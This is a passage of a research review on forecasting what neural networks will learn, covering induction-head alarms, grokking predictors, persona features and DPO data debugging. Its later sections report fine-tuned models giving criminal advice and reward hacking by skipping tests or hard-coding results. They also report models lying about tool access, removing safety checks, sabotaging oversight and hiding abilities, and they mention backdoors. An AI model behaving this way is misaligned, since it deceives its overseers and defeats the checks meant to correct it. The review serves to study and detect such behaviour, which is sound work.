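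The ratio lets a forecast adjust to the pace of training. If a different learning rate makes everything take twice as long, a forecast of a fixed training step based on the old runs is useless, but one based on the ratio shifts with the run. The registered result for the new rule is therefore better evidence of how timing scales than of when a structure will form in an individual seed.

Howe's point forecasts were more accurate than his wide interval suggested. In the five new runs, the ratio of event to alarm ranged from 1.160 to 1.226. He had fixed his central value at 1.19 beforehand, so the forecast dates were within 3% of the true ones. A follow-up could register a much narrower interval, but five runs are too few to support one yet. Even the wide interval's success in all five runs is compatible with a true coverage of 55%.

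A fixed gap between the alarm and the event might also have passed this test. The limits of 1.11 and 1.36 are almost exactly the extremes of the 80 earlier runs, so if nothing about the ratio had changed, there was about a 90% chance that all five new runs would land inside them. But an event 975 steps after the alarm also lies inside them for any alarm between about step 2,700 and step 8,900. The test separates the two rules only if the new learning rate moved the alarm outside that range. The main evidence against a fixed gap comes from the earlier experiment, where halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap.

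A constant ratio is also least surprising when the change is to the learning rate. When updates are very small, halving the learning rate makes a network follow nearly the same path in twice as many steps. Every milestone is then delayed by the same factor, so the ratio between the times of any two stays the same. This would be true of two points on the loss curve as well as two kinds of attention head. The observed delay factor of 2.27 isn't far from the 2 that this simple argument predicts.

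The picture doesn't explain the batch-size result. A smaller batch makes each step noisier but not systematically shorter, yet the gap more than doubled there too. A registered test at a new batch size would therefore be more informative than the one Howe ran. It would be better still if it included a rival forecast that multiplies the time of an early loss milestone by its own constant.

The batch-size result is hard to reconcile with the timing formula of Aoyama and colleagues, which predicts that halving the batch delays induction heads by only about 29%. If Howe's ratio held, his events came more than twice as late. The two projects used different text and defined the start of induction differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a team couldn't safely use either set of numbers for its own models.

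Howe can't explain why the warning appears five-sixths of the way to the structure's formation, and he calls this the sharpest open question in his programme. He hypothesises that different structures compete for the updates that training provides, so whatever delays the induction heads delays the whole sequence in proportion. He doesn't claim to have tested this, but the failed versions of the trap language give it some support, because the gap between the warning and the formation grew as induction was delayed.

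Because of these failures, he advises any laboratory that wants to use the method to combine the internal signal with a behavioural one, measure both often, and train blocked runs that include a trap. It should calibrate the ratio on its own models instead of adopting 1.11 to 1.36, and recalibrate after any change that might alter the pace of learning. He considers a shared library of blocked runs the most useful thing that others could take from the work.

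### The evidence from other researchers

All of these results come from one author, Howe, who registered his plans only in his own repository. He also reports several registered predictions that failed, including some from his grokking experiments, so selective reporting is less of a worry than if he had reported only successes. But as of late 2026, no one else appears to have repeated the seed experiment, even though he published the training and scoring code and the models take little compute to train.

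The nearest independent evidence comes from Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, who followed attention heads in three public models with about a billion active weights each. Xu's signal is the participation ratio, which measures in how many directions a head's output varies from one input to the next. If pᵢ is the share of the variation in direction i, the ratio is

PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

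A head that always produces nearly the same output has a ratio near 1, and a head whose output varies equally in ten directions has a ratio of 10. For every induction head that Xu sampled from the finished models, the ratio was already raised at or before the first checkpoint where the head passed a test for induction.

Showing that a signal appears "at or before" the time a structure forms is much weaker than showing a lead time. Xu used ten checkpoints per model, spaced at increasing intervals. For one model, OLMoE, the earliest public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, and the induction heads had already formed by then, so the checkpoints couldn't show a signal appearing before the heads did.

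Xu also started from heads that did become induction heads, so the result can't show how often the signal gives a false alarm. False alarms would probably be common. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), which introduces the method, describes the signal as a general sign of specialisation that doesn't distinguish induction heads from previous-token heads. In the Pythia models, some first-layer heads have a ratio of about 60 before training, because untrained heads spread their attention widely.

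A small experiment in the same paper shows that a signal can identify the right heads without giving any warning. Xu trained six seeds of a 51-million-weight model on children's stories, mixed with a task in which the model had to recall a secret code after a stretch of further text. All six models learned the task, and each used different heads. In the seed that Xu describes most fully, four heads stood out from the rest at around step 800, which was also when the model learned to retrieve the code. Disabling those heads in the trained model cut accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while disabling four others in the same layer made no difference.

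Because the head that develops a given behaviour varies between seeds, an alarm attached to one particular head, say the third in the first layer, would fail on the next seed. The alarm has to monitor every head for a type of behaviour that someone has already described.

Howe didn't measure the LLC or any susceptibility, so his success supports developmental interpretability in the broad sense but isn't evidence for or against the programme based on singular learning theory. The obvious next step would be to estimate the LLC on his models, but if each run took the 200 hours that Hoogland and colleagues needed for their two-layer model, 30 seeds would take about eight months on a single graphics processor.

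One related measurement gives little reason to expect an earlier warning. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses a general statistic, the Bayesian influence function, to track how strongly a model's losses on different tokens are linked. The experiment used a small transformer trained from scratch with frequent checkpoints, because the public Pythia checkpoints were too far apart near the transition. On random sequences whose second half repeats the first, the links between the repeated parts grew stronger as the induction heads formed, while those between other parts didn't. But the heads' induction score, the standard measurement that looks for induction directly, began to rise just before the links did.

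### Other capabilities may have no such precursor

Howe chose the precursor from a finished circuit, a method that works only if the parts of that circuit are also the parts that form first.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how language models learn to match a verb to its subject, as in "the key to the cabinets is". They followed ten seeds of a 410-million-weight Pythia model and one Pythia model with about a billion weights. At step 512, every model got less than 2% of the test pairs right because it preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the ten seeds was 96.9%. Training continued for another 141,000 steps.

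The model's internal mechanism kept changing after that, although its behaviour barely did. In the larger model, two attention heads initially carried the information about the subject to the verb, and a different head later took over. The circuit also shrank, until 18 neurons and a single head were enough to capture most of the effect. If a developer had found that head in the finished model and monitored the next run for it, and that run had gone the same way, they would have detected it long after the model had learned the grammar.

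The neurons were more stable than the heads. Of the 21 neurons that mattered most at step 18,000 in the larger model, 18 were still in the final circuit. An alarm based on neurons might work better than one based on heads, but it would have to be tested on checkpoints from before step 2,000, when the grammar was still forming.

Even a good forecast of when a model will learn induction might miss when it acquires broader in-context learning. Researchers care about induction heads largely because of their link to in-context learning. But the HAPAX models, which copied much less, still learned from context how to do tasks whose answers don't appear anywhere in the input. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* concludes that the developmental link between copying and this broader ability is weaker than researchers had supposed.

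Apart from the blocked runs, Howe's final tests used settings in which induction reliably arrives, so he only had to predict when it would arrive. A real monitor would also face skills for which it isn't clear in advance whether they will arrive at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on the same data with the same settings performed very differently depending only on the seed. On a counting task, models of certain sizes fell into two separate groups, one doing well and the other badly. A run that fails by chance should look much more like a successful one than a blocked run does, because the data and architecture are identical. An alarm that could tell those two groups apart before their scores diverged would therefore be much stronger evidence than one that stayed silent in runs where the capability was impossible.

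## Which registered predictions failed?

Howe lists eleven failures alongside his successful forecasts. Four met what he calls kill criteria, results he had agreed in advance would count against a claim. Three of the four came from grokking experiments, and he designed the later language-model tests around what had gone wrong.

### Forecasting grokking from the size of the weights

Howe analysed 466 training runs of small transformers learning modular arithmetic and simple networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. He intervened in some runs, for example by holding the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) constant. The interventions changed the time to grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

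In an ordinary run, weight decay gradually shrinks the norm, so its value is a rough guide to how close the network is to grokking. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, showed that the norm also affects the timing. They held it at ten different levels and found that the delay before grokking grew exponentially:

delay ∝ e^(7.64ρ)

Here ρ is the norm relative to a reference value. Raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubles the delay, and raising it from 0.85 to 1.25, the lowest and highest levels tested, multiplies the delay by about 21.

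Howe's forecaster combined several measurements that he had reason to link with grokking. On held-out seeds, its median lead was 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, and it raised no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. He then registered four predictions for new runs, including some with the norm held at a value he had not used before. All four came true, and the median lead was 18,000 steps, compared with the required 5,200.

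He also fitted forecasters only to ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions. For an alarm based only on the norm, the median lead time fell to zero, because the interventions held the norm at levels where ordinary networks never grok. The forecaster with several inputs also lost its lead time.

### Why a quiet alarm can miss events after a change of recipe

The reason for the second loss is less obvious, since some of the inputs had nothing to do with the norm. Suppose one input measures how much of the right structure the network's representations already contain. It rises before grokking, but it also rises in some networks that never grok. A forecaster fitted to ordinary runs can avoid those false alarms by also requiring the norm to have fallen below a certain value. If the developer then changes the training recipe so that networks grok at a higher norm, they never meet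 that requirement, and the forecaster fails to predict that they will grok.

When Howe used the representation measurement without any such condition, it kept a median lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps under the interventions, but it was prone to false alarms in runs that resembled successful ones. The inputs that prevent false alarms on familiar runs can therefore be the ones that stop working when the recipe changes.

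Howe partly solved the problem by taking the norm condition from earlier experiments instead of fitting it. Those experiments had shown the range of norms in which networks can generalise. With this condition, the alarm kept a median lead of 12,400 steps under the interventions, 53% of the delay, and missed no events. This approach requires someone to have already worked out what the norm does.

Even a well-supported law relating the delay to the norm may not hold when the training setup changes. In a companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), Howe held the norm fixed at values from 35 to 70, with and without an extra training signal that encourages useful representations. The delay scaled with the norm by a different exponent in each case, so a formula fitted without the extra signal would mispredict the delay when the signal is added.

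Howe's fitted thresholds also failed to transfer between the digit and arithmetic tasks, in either direction. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports a similar problem within modular arithmetic. A fixed alarm rule worked in only some cases when the researchers changed the modulus or the share of the table used for training, and it gave less warning for multiplication than for addition. When they halved the learning rate in response to the alarm, one of ten networks failed to grok, while none failed when they halved it at a fixed or random step. One failure is weak evidence of harm, but acting on the alarm brought at most a marginal speed-up.

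*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports a larger test. The researchers set its pass mark before looking at the outcomes but did not register it externally. They used measurements taken at epoch 1,000 in 998 runs to predict whether a network would grok and keep the skill, then tested the forecast on 50 runs at two new weight decay settings. The forecast scored an AUC of 0.678, below the pass mark of 0.85, where guessing scores 0.5. AUC is the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen run with the outcome above one without it. The paper therefore describes the signals as "correlational only". In a second model of the same data, the most informative single input was the weight decay setting, which a developer knows without measuring anything.

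### Failed runs that looked better than successful ones

On the algorithmic task, no forecaster met Howe's limit of 5% false alarms. His collection included networks that had formed the right internal structure but could not generalise for some other reason. These blocked networks showed more apparent progress than the successful ones showed before grokking, so they would also trigger any threshold low enough to warn of a real event. His induction alarm later showed the same weakness on the trap language.

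Howe also discarded a fit that had used only one negative run. With one negative run, a rule meets any false-alarm limit if it raises no alarm in that run, so he now requires at least five negative runs on each side of a split. Five is still very few, since a rule that raises no alarm in any of them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 45%.

A signal that needed no labels or prior knowledge of the circuit failed its registered confirmation test. Howe computed it from the spectrum of the network's internals. On validation data, before he registered the test, its lead was 34,200 steps, more than three times that of the forecaster with several inputs. But it gave false alarms in new blocked runs, and within individual runs it mostly detected his interventions rather than the approach of grokking.

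Suppose, for example, that ordinary networks grok at around step 50,000 and treated ones at around step 5,000. Any measurement that the treatment changes will correlate strongly with grokking time across all the networks, even if it has no relation to grokking time within either group. A researcher could catch this by checking each group separately.

### Wrong guesses about the language models

Some of Howe's predictions failed because his method did better than he expected. In his first artificial language, he predicted that previous-token heads would form in the blocked runs and cause false alarms, but they didn't. The highest score in those runs was 0.061, below the alarm threshold of 0.10. He built the trap language because of this result, and correctly predicted that the simple alarm would fail there. He had already included the combined alarm in the registration for that test, so he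 did not design that alarm around the trap results.

Another prediction failed because its criterion was badly chosen. Howe had registered only rank correlation for comparing his alarm with the loss curve, and the two tied on it, even though the alarm had a much longer lead time. He reported the failure and now always reports correlation and lead time together.

He also found that the small improvement in copying before the main jump did not predict timing; its rank correlation with the event was −0.03. This is some evidence that an early behavioural alarm would have predicted less well than the internal one in that language, although a higher threshold might have done better.

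### Does the history add anything to the latest checkpoint?

Developmental researchers follow a network through training partly because they expect its past to be informative. Hofmann and Mäder (2026) tested a version of this assumption in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*. If the latest checkpoint alone gives as good a forecast as the training history, a developer who only wants the forecast doesn't need the earlier checkpoints.

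Small networks trained on 12 tasks for 100 updates each, then on a final task, the same for every network, for 400 updates. During the first 12 tasks, some networks cycled through the same three directions in the task space, some had a new direction each time, and others alternated between tasks that resembled the final one and tasks that nearly reversed it.

At four points during the shared task, Hofmann and Mäder copied each network and trained the copy for 100 updates on a new task. This short burst of training is their probe, and the quantity to predict is the average fall in loss:

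Y = (1/100) · Σ (L₀ − Lₖ), for k from 1 to 100

L₀ is the loss on the new task at the start, and Lₖ is the loss after k updates. The baseline forecast used 748 measurements of the current checkpoint, including its loss on the new task and the effect of one trial update. The rival forecast added a summary of the network's history in at most four numbers. Hofmann and Mäder decided in advance that the summary had to reduce the forecast error by at least 10%, with the lower end of a 90% interval for that reduction above zero.

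The summary made the forecast worse, with a gain of −21.4% (90% interval −91.9% to 8.1%). A more flexible model of the history had a gain of −23.8%. It fitted the training histories better than the baseline but did much worse on the validation histories, so it had probably overfitted, with only 24 histories to learn from. A simpler summary, added after the first result was seen, changed the error very little (−0.9%).

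The baseline's error also rose on new data, from 0.326 on the histories used for fitting to 1.328 on the test histories, which involved new tasks as well. The comparison is therefore between two forecasts that both generalized poorly.

### Checking that the probe could register a change

A probe that misses real differences between networks will show no benefit from the history even if there is one. Hofmann and Mäder therefore made a known change and checked whether the probe detected it. Because each hidden unit in their networks outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input unchanged, dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by eight and multiplying its outgoing weights by eight leaves the network's function exactly the same. But gradient descent then takes different steps, so the network should respond differently to further training.

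The probe failed the check in the first round. With a twofold rescaling of a quarter of the hidden units, the median effect was 0.205, below the required 0.25. The reliability of repeated measurements was also too low for one kind of task, at 0.781 against a required 0.80. Under the registered rules, the main hypothesis was neither supported nor rejected.

Hofmann and Mäder then fixed a plan for a second round, with stronger rescalings, twice as many histories and a slightly shorter measuring window. They already knew the first prediction results, but they did not change the prediction criteria or the fitted models. The median effect rose from 0.208 for the twofold rescaling to 0.684 for the fourfold and 1.447 for the eightfold. Averaging three repeats raised the reliability to 0.940. The probe can therefore detect large rescalings, but the effect of the twofold rescaling was still below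 the threshold.

Another prediction failed in a different check. In six extra histories, the researchers reset the 25 least active units of each hidden layer every 400 updates. They predicted that the probe would distinguish these networks from unaltered ones at all four checkpoints. It did so clearly just after a reset but not 100 or 200 updates later, either because the effect of the reset had faded or because the probe couldn't detect what remained. At 300 updates it found a small difference, which the researchers can't explain.

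*An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) reports no change on one of its measures, but simulations indicated that the test could not have detected one, so the paper calls the null result uninformative. The study also departed from its registration because the training code saved the weights later than the plan required.

### Why six test histories aren't enough

Hofmann and Mäder's test set contains 72 responses from only six networks. The 12 responses from each network share the same past, so if the history summary fits one network poorly, the predictions for all 12 may be less accurate. This is why the interval is 100 percentage points wide.

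The interval's upper end, 8.1%, is below the required 10%, so the result counts against the registered claim. But a gain of 5% is well inside the interval, and with six networks the ends of the interval are rough. Hofmann and Mäder calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10% would require between 195 and 276 test histories, and the same chance of detecting a gain of 5% would require between 723 and 1,035.

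### History helped early in a run

In their second study, they forecast a more distant target, the error at the end of training. They trained 1,560 small networks on 13 families of mathematical functions for up to 240 epochs, and made forecasts after 12, 24 and 48 epochs. They tested the forecasters on each family after fitting them on the other twelve. The table gives the average error in predicting the logarithm of the final test error.

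| Basis of the forecast | After 12 epochs | After 24 epochs | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current validation error | 0.680 | 0.496 | 0.319 |
| Model of the latest measurements | 0.545 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| Short summary of the history | 0.474 | 0.392 | 0.316 |

After 12 epochs, the history summary was 30.3% more accurate than using the current validation error as the forecast (90% interval 15.8 to 39.4). After 48 epochs, the difference was 0.8%, and the interval ran from −19.8 to 15.2.

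The registered thresholds applied only at epoch 48 and compared models that used the history with the model of the latest measurements. A transformer that read the whole history missed one of the two thresholds, improving predictions in 8 of the 13 families when at least 9 were required. It met the other, with an average improvement of 15.1% against a required 10%. That threshold was easier to meet because, by epoch 48, the model of the latest measurements predicted worse than the raw validation error did.

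The early advantage, which had no registered threshold, may also depend on the forecaster being tested on an unfamiliar kind of task. When the training runs included all 13 families, the history summary (error 0.499) was no better at epoch 12 than the model based on the latest measurements (error 0.464).

Hofmann and Mäder suggest that history is informative only while the current state doesn't yet reveal much about the target. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and they call their combined evidence exploratory. Howe also called his ratio rule exploratory at first.

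Hofmann and Mäder, like Howe, didn't measure the LLC, so these failures don't count against the narrow programme. An LLC estimate needs only one checkpoint, so in Hofmann and Mäder's terms it describes the current state, although the developmental stages that Hoogland and colleagues drew from the LLC curve depend on the history. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In that study, the LLC peaked at about step 400 and then declined continuously, with no distinct event before the models acquired new capabilities. A measure of how many directions the representations use did change before the new capabilities appeared on hard tasks, but it was little better than chance at ordering tasks of similar difficulty.

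### Internal signs that came too late or too early

Howe's alarm depends on previous-token heads, so a sign that one of those heads was about to form would give even more warning. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, looked for such a sign in two Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights. In the finished models, previous-token heads have a distinctive rotational pattern in the matrix that an attention head uses to compare tokens. Li registered the question of whether this pattern would identify these heads before they formed.

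Ranking heads at step 512 by one measure of the previous-token pattern did not identify the head that would become the main previous-token head. That head ranked in the bottom 4% at step 512, then rose to roughly the top tenth by step 1,000. Its attention to the previous token was already 0.37 at step 512, so measuring the attention directly would have worked better.

Li also trained small models under a penalty that removed the rotational pattern. The strong form of the registered prediction failed because the models still learned induction, only about 1.4 times more slowly. They built the previous-token head in a different way, so an alarm that relied on the usual pattern would have missed it.

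In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights. The probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from step 1,000 onwards in every model, but the largest model's own answers didn't reach a comparable AUC of 0.9 until the last checkpoint, step 143,000. Changing the activity along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint.

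Xun had registered tests of whether development shifted consistently with model size and whether it moved in a consistent direction over training, and both were indeterminate. Of 191 combinations of model, checkpoint and task, 66 went backwards on the registered measure of progress. The probe's early success also doesn't show whether it would have worked on an untrained network, because step 1,000 was the first checkpoint Xun tested.

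## Can internal measurements predict what fine-tuning will teach?

Internal measurements can predict what fine-tuning will teach to some extent. In the strongest result so far, researchers used a model to measure a dataset before training the model on it, and the measurements closely matched the average changes that training produced. The match was looser for behaviours that appear only on certain kinds of prompt, and developers are most likely to overlook these behaviours.

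Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to make it more polite or better at writing code. The runs can be short. OpenAI's researchers once undid a model's bad behaviour in 35 steps, whereas Howe's toy models took several thousand steps to learn induction. So a company can fine-tune the same model many times, including harmless runs to measure false alarms.

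When fine-tuning takes little compute, a developer can do a trial run and test the result instead of forecasting it. An internal forecast is then worth having only if it takes less compute than the trial run or detects something the tests would miss.

### A direction for each trait

At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, its activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which treat a character trait such as flattery as a direction in the space of these lists. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that researchers can extract such a direction automatically from nothing more than a description of the trait. They collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, record the model's activations on both groups, and subtract one average from the other:

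v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

A new piece of text with activation h then gets the score

s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

which measures how far its activation lies along the trait's direction. During or after fine-tuning, a rising score on the model's own answers is a sign that the trait is getting stronger.

To make a forecast, a researcher would compute the score on the training data before the run. Suppose the responses in a dataset score 3 on average, and the model's own answers to the same prompts score 1. Training on the dataset should push the model towards the trait, and the gap of 2 indicates how strongly. The researcher subtracts the model's own score because some topics may raise the score regardless of the answer.

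The researcher can finish this calculation before the first step of training, so nothing stands in the way of registering it.

Some evidence suggests that these directions matter in training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) built a vector for playfulness in the same way and added the resulting playfulness score to the quantity that training maximises. The more weight they gave the score, the more playful the model became, while its general ability fell roughly in proportion. But they chose the trait and trained for it deliberately, which is different from predicting what a model will learn from an ordinary dataset.

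Each vector also covers only the trait someone described. A developer with vectors for flattery and cruelty would get no warning that a model is learning to make up web links.

### An internal feature and a silent test

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour after narrow training. For example, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 pieces of insecure code starts giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After they trained GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance, its suggestions to a user who wanted to make money quickly included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

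To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features. They gave the model 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by their average rise in activity across nine misaligned models. They then tested each of the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding the feature to the model's activations. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was one they called the toxic persona, which is normally active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

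The rise in this feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This result is less impressive because Wang and colleagues had picked the feature from among those that rose most in misaligned models.

The claim of an early signal comes from another experiment, which kept the dataset at 6,000 examples but varied how many were bad. The test prompts revealed mild misalignment only once a quarter of the data was bad for health advice, or three quarters for code. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the misalignment score was still 0%.

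"Early" here means at a low percentage of bad data, not early in training. Each point in the comparison is a separate model that had finished training. The model with 5% bad data never became misaligned on this test, so if we score the feature as an alarm for misalignment, as Howe scored his, the alarm at 5% was false.

The feature might still be useful to a developer, either as a sensitive detector of contaminated data or as a sign of misbehaviour too rare for 44 prompts to reveal. But the obvious alternative for detecting contaminated data is to ask the model for some code and count the vulnerabilities. If that count also rises at 5%, the developer doesn't need the feature for that purpose.

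Testing how early internal measurements can predict misalignment would require checkpoints from runs that end in misalignment, along with runs on correct data to count false alarms. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a similar test as future work, which would track internal measurements throughout fine-tuning and compare them with those from matched benign runs.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, so nobody could have chosen them because they had changed in misaligned models. It also compares them with the same number of random directions. This is better evidence that fine-tuning strengthens something the model already had. It would become a forecast if researchers could use the measurement to predict which datasets will cause misalignment.

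In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four models with public weights, including features for deception and manipulation. Steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The persona explanation therefore isn't limited to GPT-4o, but Vetter and colleagues, too, compared models before and after fine-tuning, when they already knew the outcome.

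### Reward hacking

A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of this in programming tasks, such as skipping the tests or writing the expected results into the code. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active in it than in a comparison model fine-tuned on honest answers.

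This is better evidence than the 5% result because the model had learned other bad behaviors. It claimed to have results from tools it couldn't access, was more likely to remove safety checks, and invented facts about events after its training data ended. So the feature indicated a problem that the main test had missed. Wang and colleagues call this suggestive evidence of an early warning, which seems fair, although they measured the feature and the behaviors in the same finished model.

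A developer who monitored only the toxic persona feature might also have got no warning if lying about tools had been the model's only bad habit. Adding that feature to GPT-4o made it more willing to remove safety checks and invent facts, but no more willing to lie about tools. A different feature did increase lying about tools, and the researchers found it by examining the model that had learned to cheat.

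They followed a second model, from the o3-mini family, through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. By the end, it was cheating on about 80% of programming tasks, and it had become more likely to lie about tools and sabotage oversight. Both of these behaviours decreased in the comparison model, which had a stricter grader. These are all measurements of behaviour. A model that cheats on a tenth of its tasks today will probably cheat more next week if the grader doesn't change, so a forecast based on internal measurements has to be more accurate than one extrapolated from the current cheating rate.

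A predictor must also use measurements of one checkpoint to estimate something about a later one. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) show that probes trained on early checkpoints still work on later ones. But the probes estimate the current performance of each checkpoint they are applied to, so they cut evaluation time from an hour to about 3 minutes without forecasting later performance.

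### Reading the data before the run

Companies often fine-tune on preference data, which pairs each prompt with a chosen response and a rejected one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. But chosen responses may differ from rejected ones in ways nobody intended to reward.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* claims that the company can tell from such a dataset which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken. Goodfire sells an interpretability platform and is building the method into it. The underlying research is the paper by Bhalla and colleagues, which starts from a standard result about the best possible outcome of this kind of training:

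π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β controls how far training may move the model. Suppose responses with web links earn 0.2 more reward than responses without, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a link by e², or about 7.4. A model that included links in 1% of its answers would include them in about 7% after training, but one that never included links still wouldn't, because zero times 7.4 is zero.

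So a forecaster needs to know which concepts separate chosen from rejected responses, and whether the model already produces them. Bhalla and colleagues used Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, and an 8-billion-weight Llama model that had been through an earlier round of fine-tuning but not DPO. They trained a sparse autoencoder on this model and grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. A feature counts as present in a response if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens. For each pair of responses, a feature scores +1 if it is present only in the chosen one, −1 if it is present only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. A cluster's score is the average of its features' scores. For example, a cluster of ten features scores 0.3 if four are present only in the chosen response and one is present only in the rejected response.

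They sampled answers from the model before and after DPO and measured how much each cluster had changed. The scores from the data explained 90% of the variance in these changes (R² = 0.9). A forecast that predicted the change separately for each kind of prompt had an R² of 0.58.

Unlike most of the signals in earlier sections, this calculation needs nothing from after the run, which is a strength. But Bhalla and colleagues don't report registering their forecasts in advance, and both figures come from one model and one dataset. They measured responses to prompts from Dolci, so we don't know how well the forecast would hold for other kinds of prompts. They did split the data in half and keep only the associations that pointed the same way in both halves, which guards against flukes in the data but doesn't test the forecast on a new training run.

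The main results also don't compare the method with a simpler forecast. DPO directly rewards whatever distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, so a high correlation on average isn't very surprising. If the chosen responses are longer, for instance, they will contain more features, and a forecast based only on length might explain part of the change. Goodfire argues that a language model reading the dataset would have to guess what another model will learn, whereas its own method measures it. That may be right, but testing it requires scoring the language model's predictions too and comparing the results.

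The autoencoder is at layer 24 of the model according to the main text, but at layer 20 according to the appendix. Anyone repeating the work would have to resolve this discrepancy first.

### Fish, physics and invented links

The best evidence for the method comes from the weaker of its two forecasts. The kinds of prompt it identifies often make up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, and a standard test can easily miss what a model learns from so few examples. Goodfire expected DPO on Dolci to make the model more sycophantic, but general tests showed almost no change. The method predicted a narrower effect, and after training the model did praise users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. Other clusters pointed to invented links on sensitive topics, an ability to recognise which benchmark a question came from, and a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass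 gas in a pond and kill the fish. All of these increased after DPO.

This is a good argument against relying on a trial run instead, since nobody would have written a test for the fish. But Bhalla and colleagues present these as some of the most interesting and egregious examples, so we can't calculate a hit rate from them. We would also need to count the clusters that ranked just as high but led to no change in behavior.

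The forecast about safety has broader support. The data contained many pairs in which the chosen response complied with a harmful request, often because the request was presented as fiction. After DPO, the Llama model complied with harmful requests more often, and so did three other models, the largest with 70 billion weights.

Attempts to prevent the narrow behaviours were less successful. Of the four that Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce, only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount. After they filtered out the objectionable fan fiction, DPO still moved the model somewhat towards writing it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from the earlier round of fine-tuning, and suggest that other preference pairs about fan fiction had reinforced a habit the model already had. If so, the forecast leaves out the influence of earlier training.

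The theory treats concepts as independent, but training a model to use less bold type also made it use fewer emojis and tables. A forecast that considers one concept at a time will miss these side effects.

The starting model also matters. An OpenAI version of GPT-4o that would answer every request gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it. Further training on harmless human-written answers made this worse, which someone who inspected only the new data would have had no reason to expect.

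Goodfire also tested its method on a known problem by planting references to goblins in the data, which led the model to mention goblins in about half its responses. The company reports that its method found and removed the problem, but the experiment in the paper mainly tests the removal. The researchers had built their goblin detector from examples of the trait, so they knew what they were looking for, unlike investigators in a blinded search for implanted behaviours.

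### Traits that nobody has named

Wang and colleagues also tried a version of their search that didn't need a description of the bad trait. It ignored the misalignment test and looked only at which features had become more active on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three features for sarcasm were among the top 100 of 2.1 million features, which is encouraging. But Wang and colleagues don't know how to work out which of those 100 cause harm without a test for the harm. They add that theirs was an easy case, because the bad behaviour was prominent, the training was brief and narrow, and everyone already knew what had gone wrong.

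Bhalla and colleagues don't name traits in advance either. Their method pairs 814 clusters of features with 512 clusters of data, giving over 400,000 possible associations before filtering. A language model labels each cluster, and a person looks through the ranking for anything alarming. The list is so long that someone reading it after training can nearly always find an entry that matches what the model learned.

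For this reason, a score calculated after all the runs have finished is weaker evidence than a forecast committed to before a run, even if the same formula produces both and the researcher held out some of the runs. A real test is feasible for fine-tuning. Researchers could take a new preference dataset and publish the twenty behaviours that the method ranks highest, plus twenty drawn at random from the middle of the ranking. A language model given a sample of the data would produce a third list of twenty. The researchers would write test prompts and a pass mark for each behaviour before training. After the run, graders who don't know which list a behaviour came from would score all sixty. The method fails if its top twenty increase no more often than the random twenty, and it adds nothing if the language model's list does just as well. Researchers could similarly compare Wang and Murfet's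 patterning, which uses internal measurements to choose training data, with choosing the data by hand.

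## Have implanted behaviours been found by investigators who did not know them?

Investigators who didn't know what to look for have found implanted behaviours several times, but their record is mixed. In one blinded test, the investigators missed a model that was hiding its abilities and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. These tests used models that had finished training. None of the studies discussed here tested a signal measured during training in a comparable way, although two measured a backdoor while it was forming.

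### Human teams

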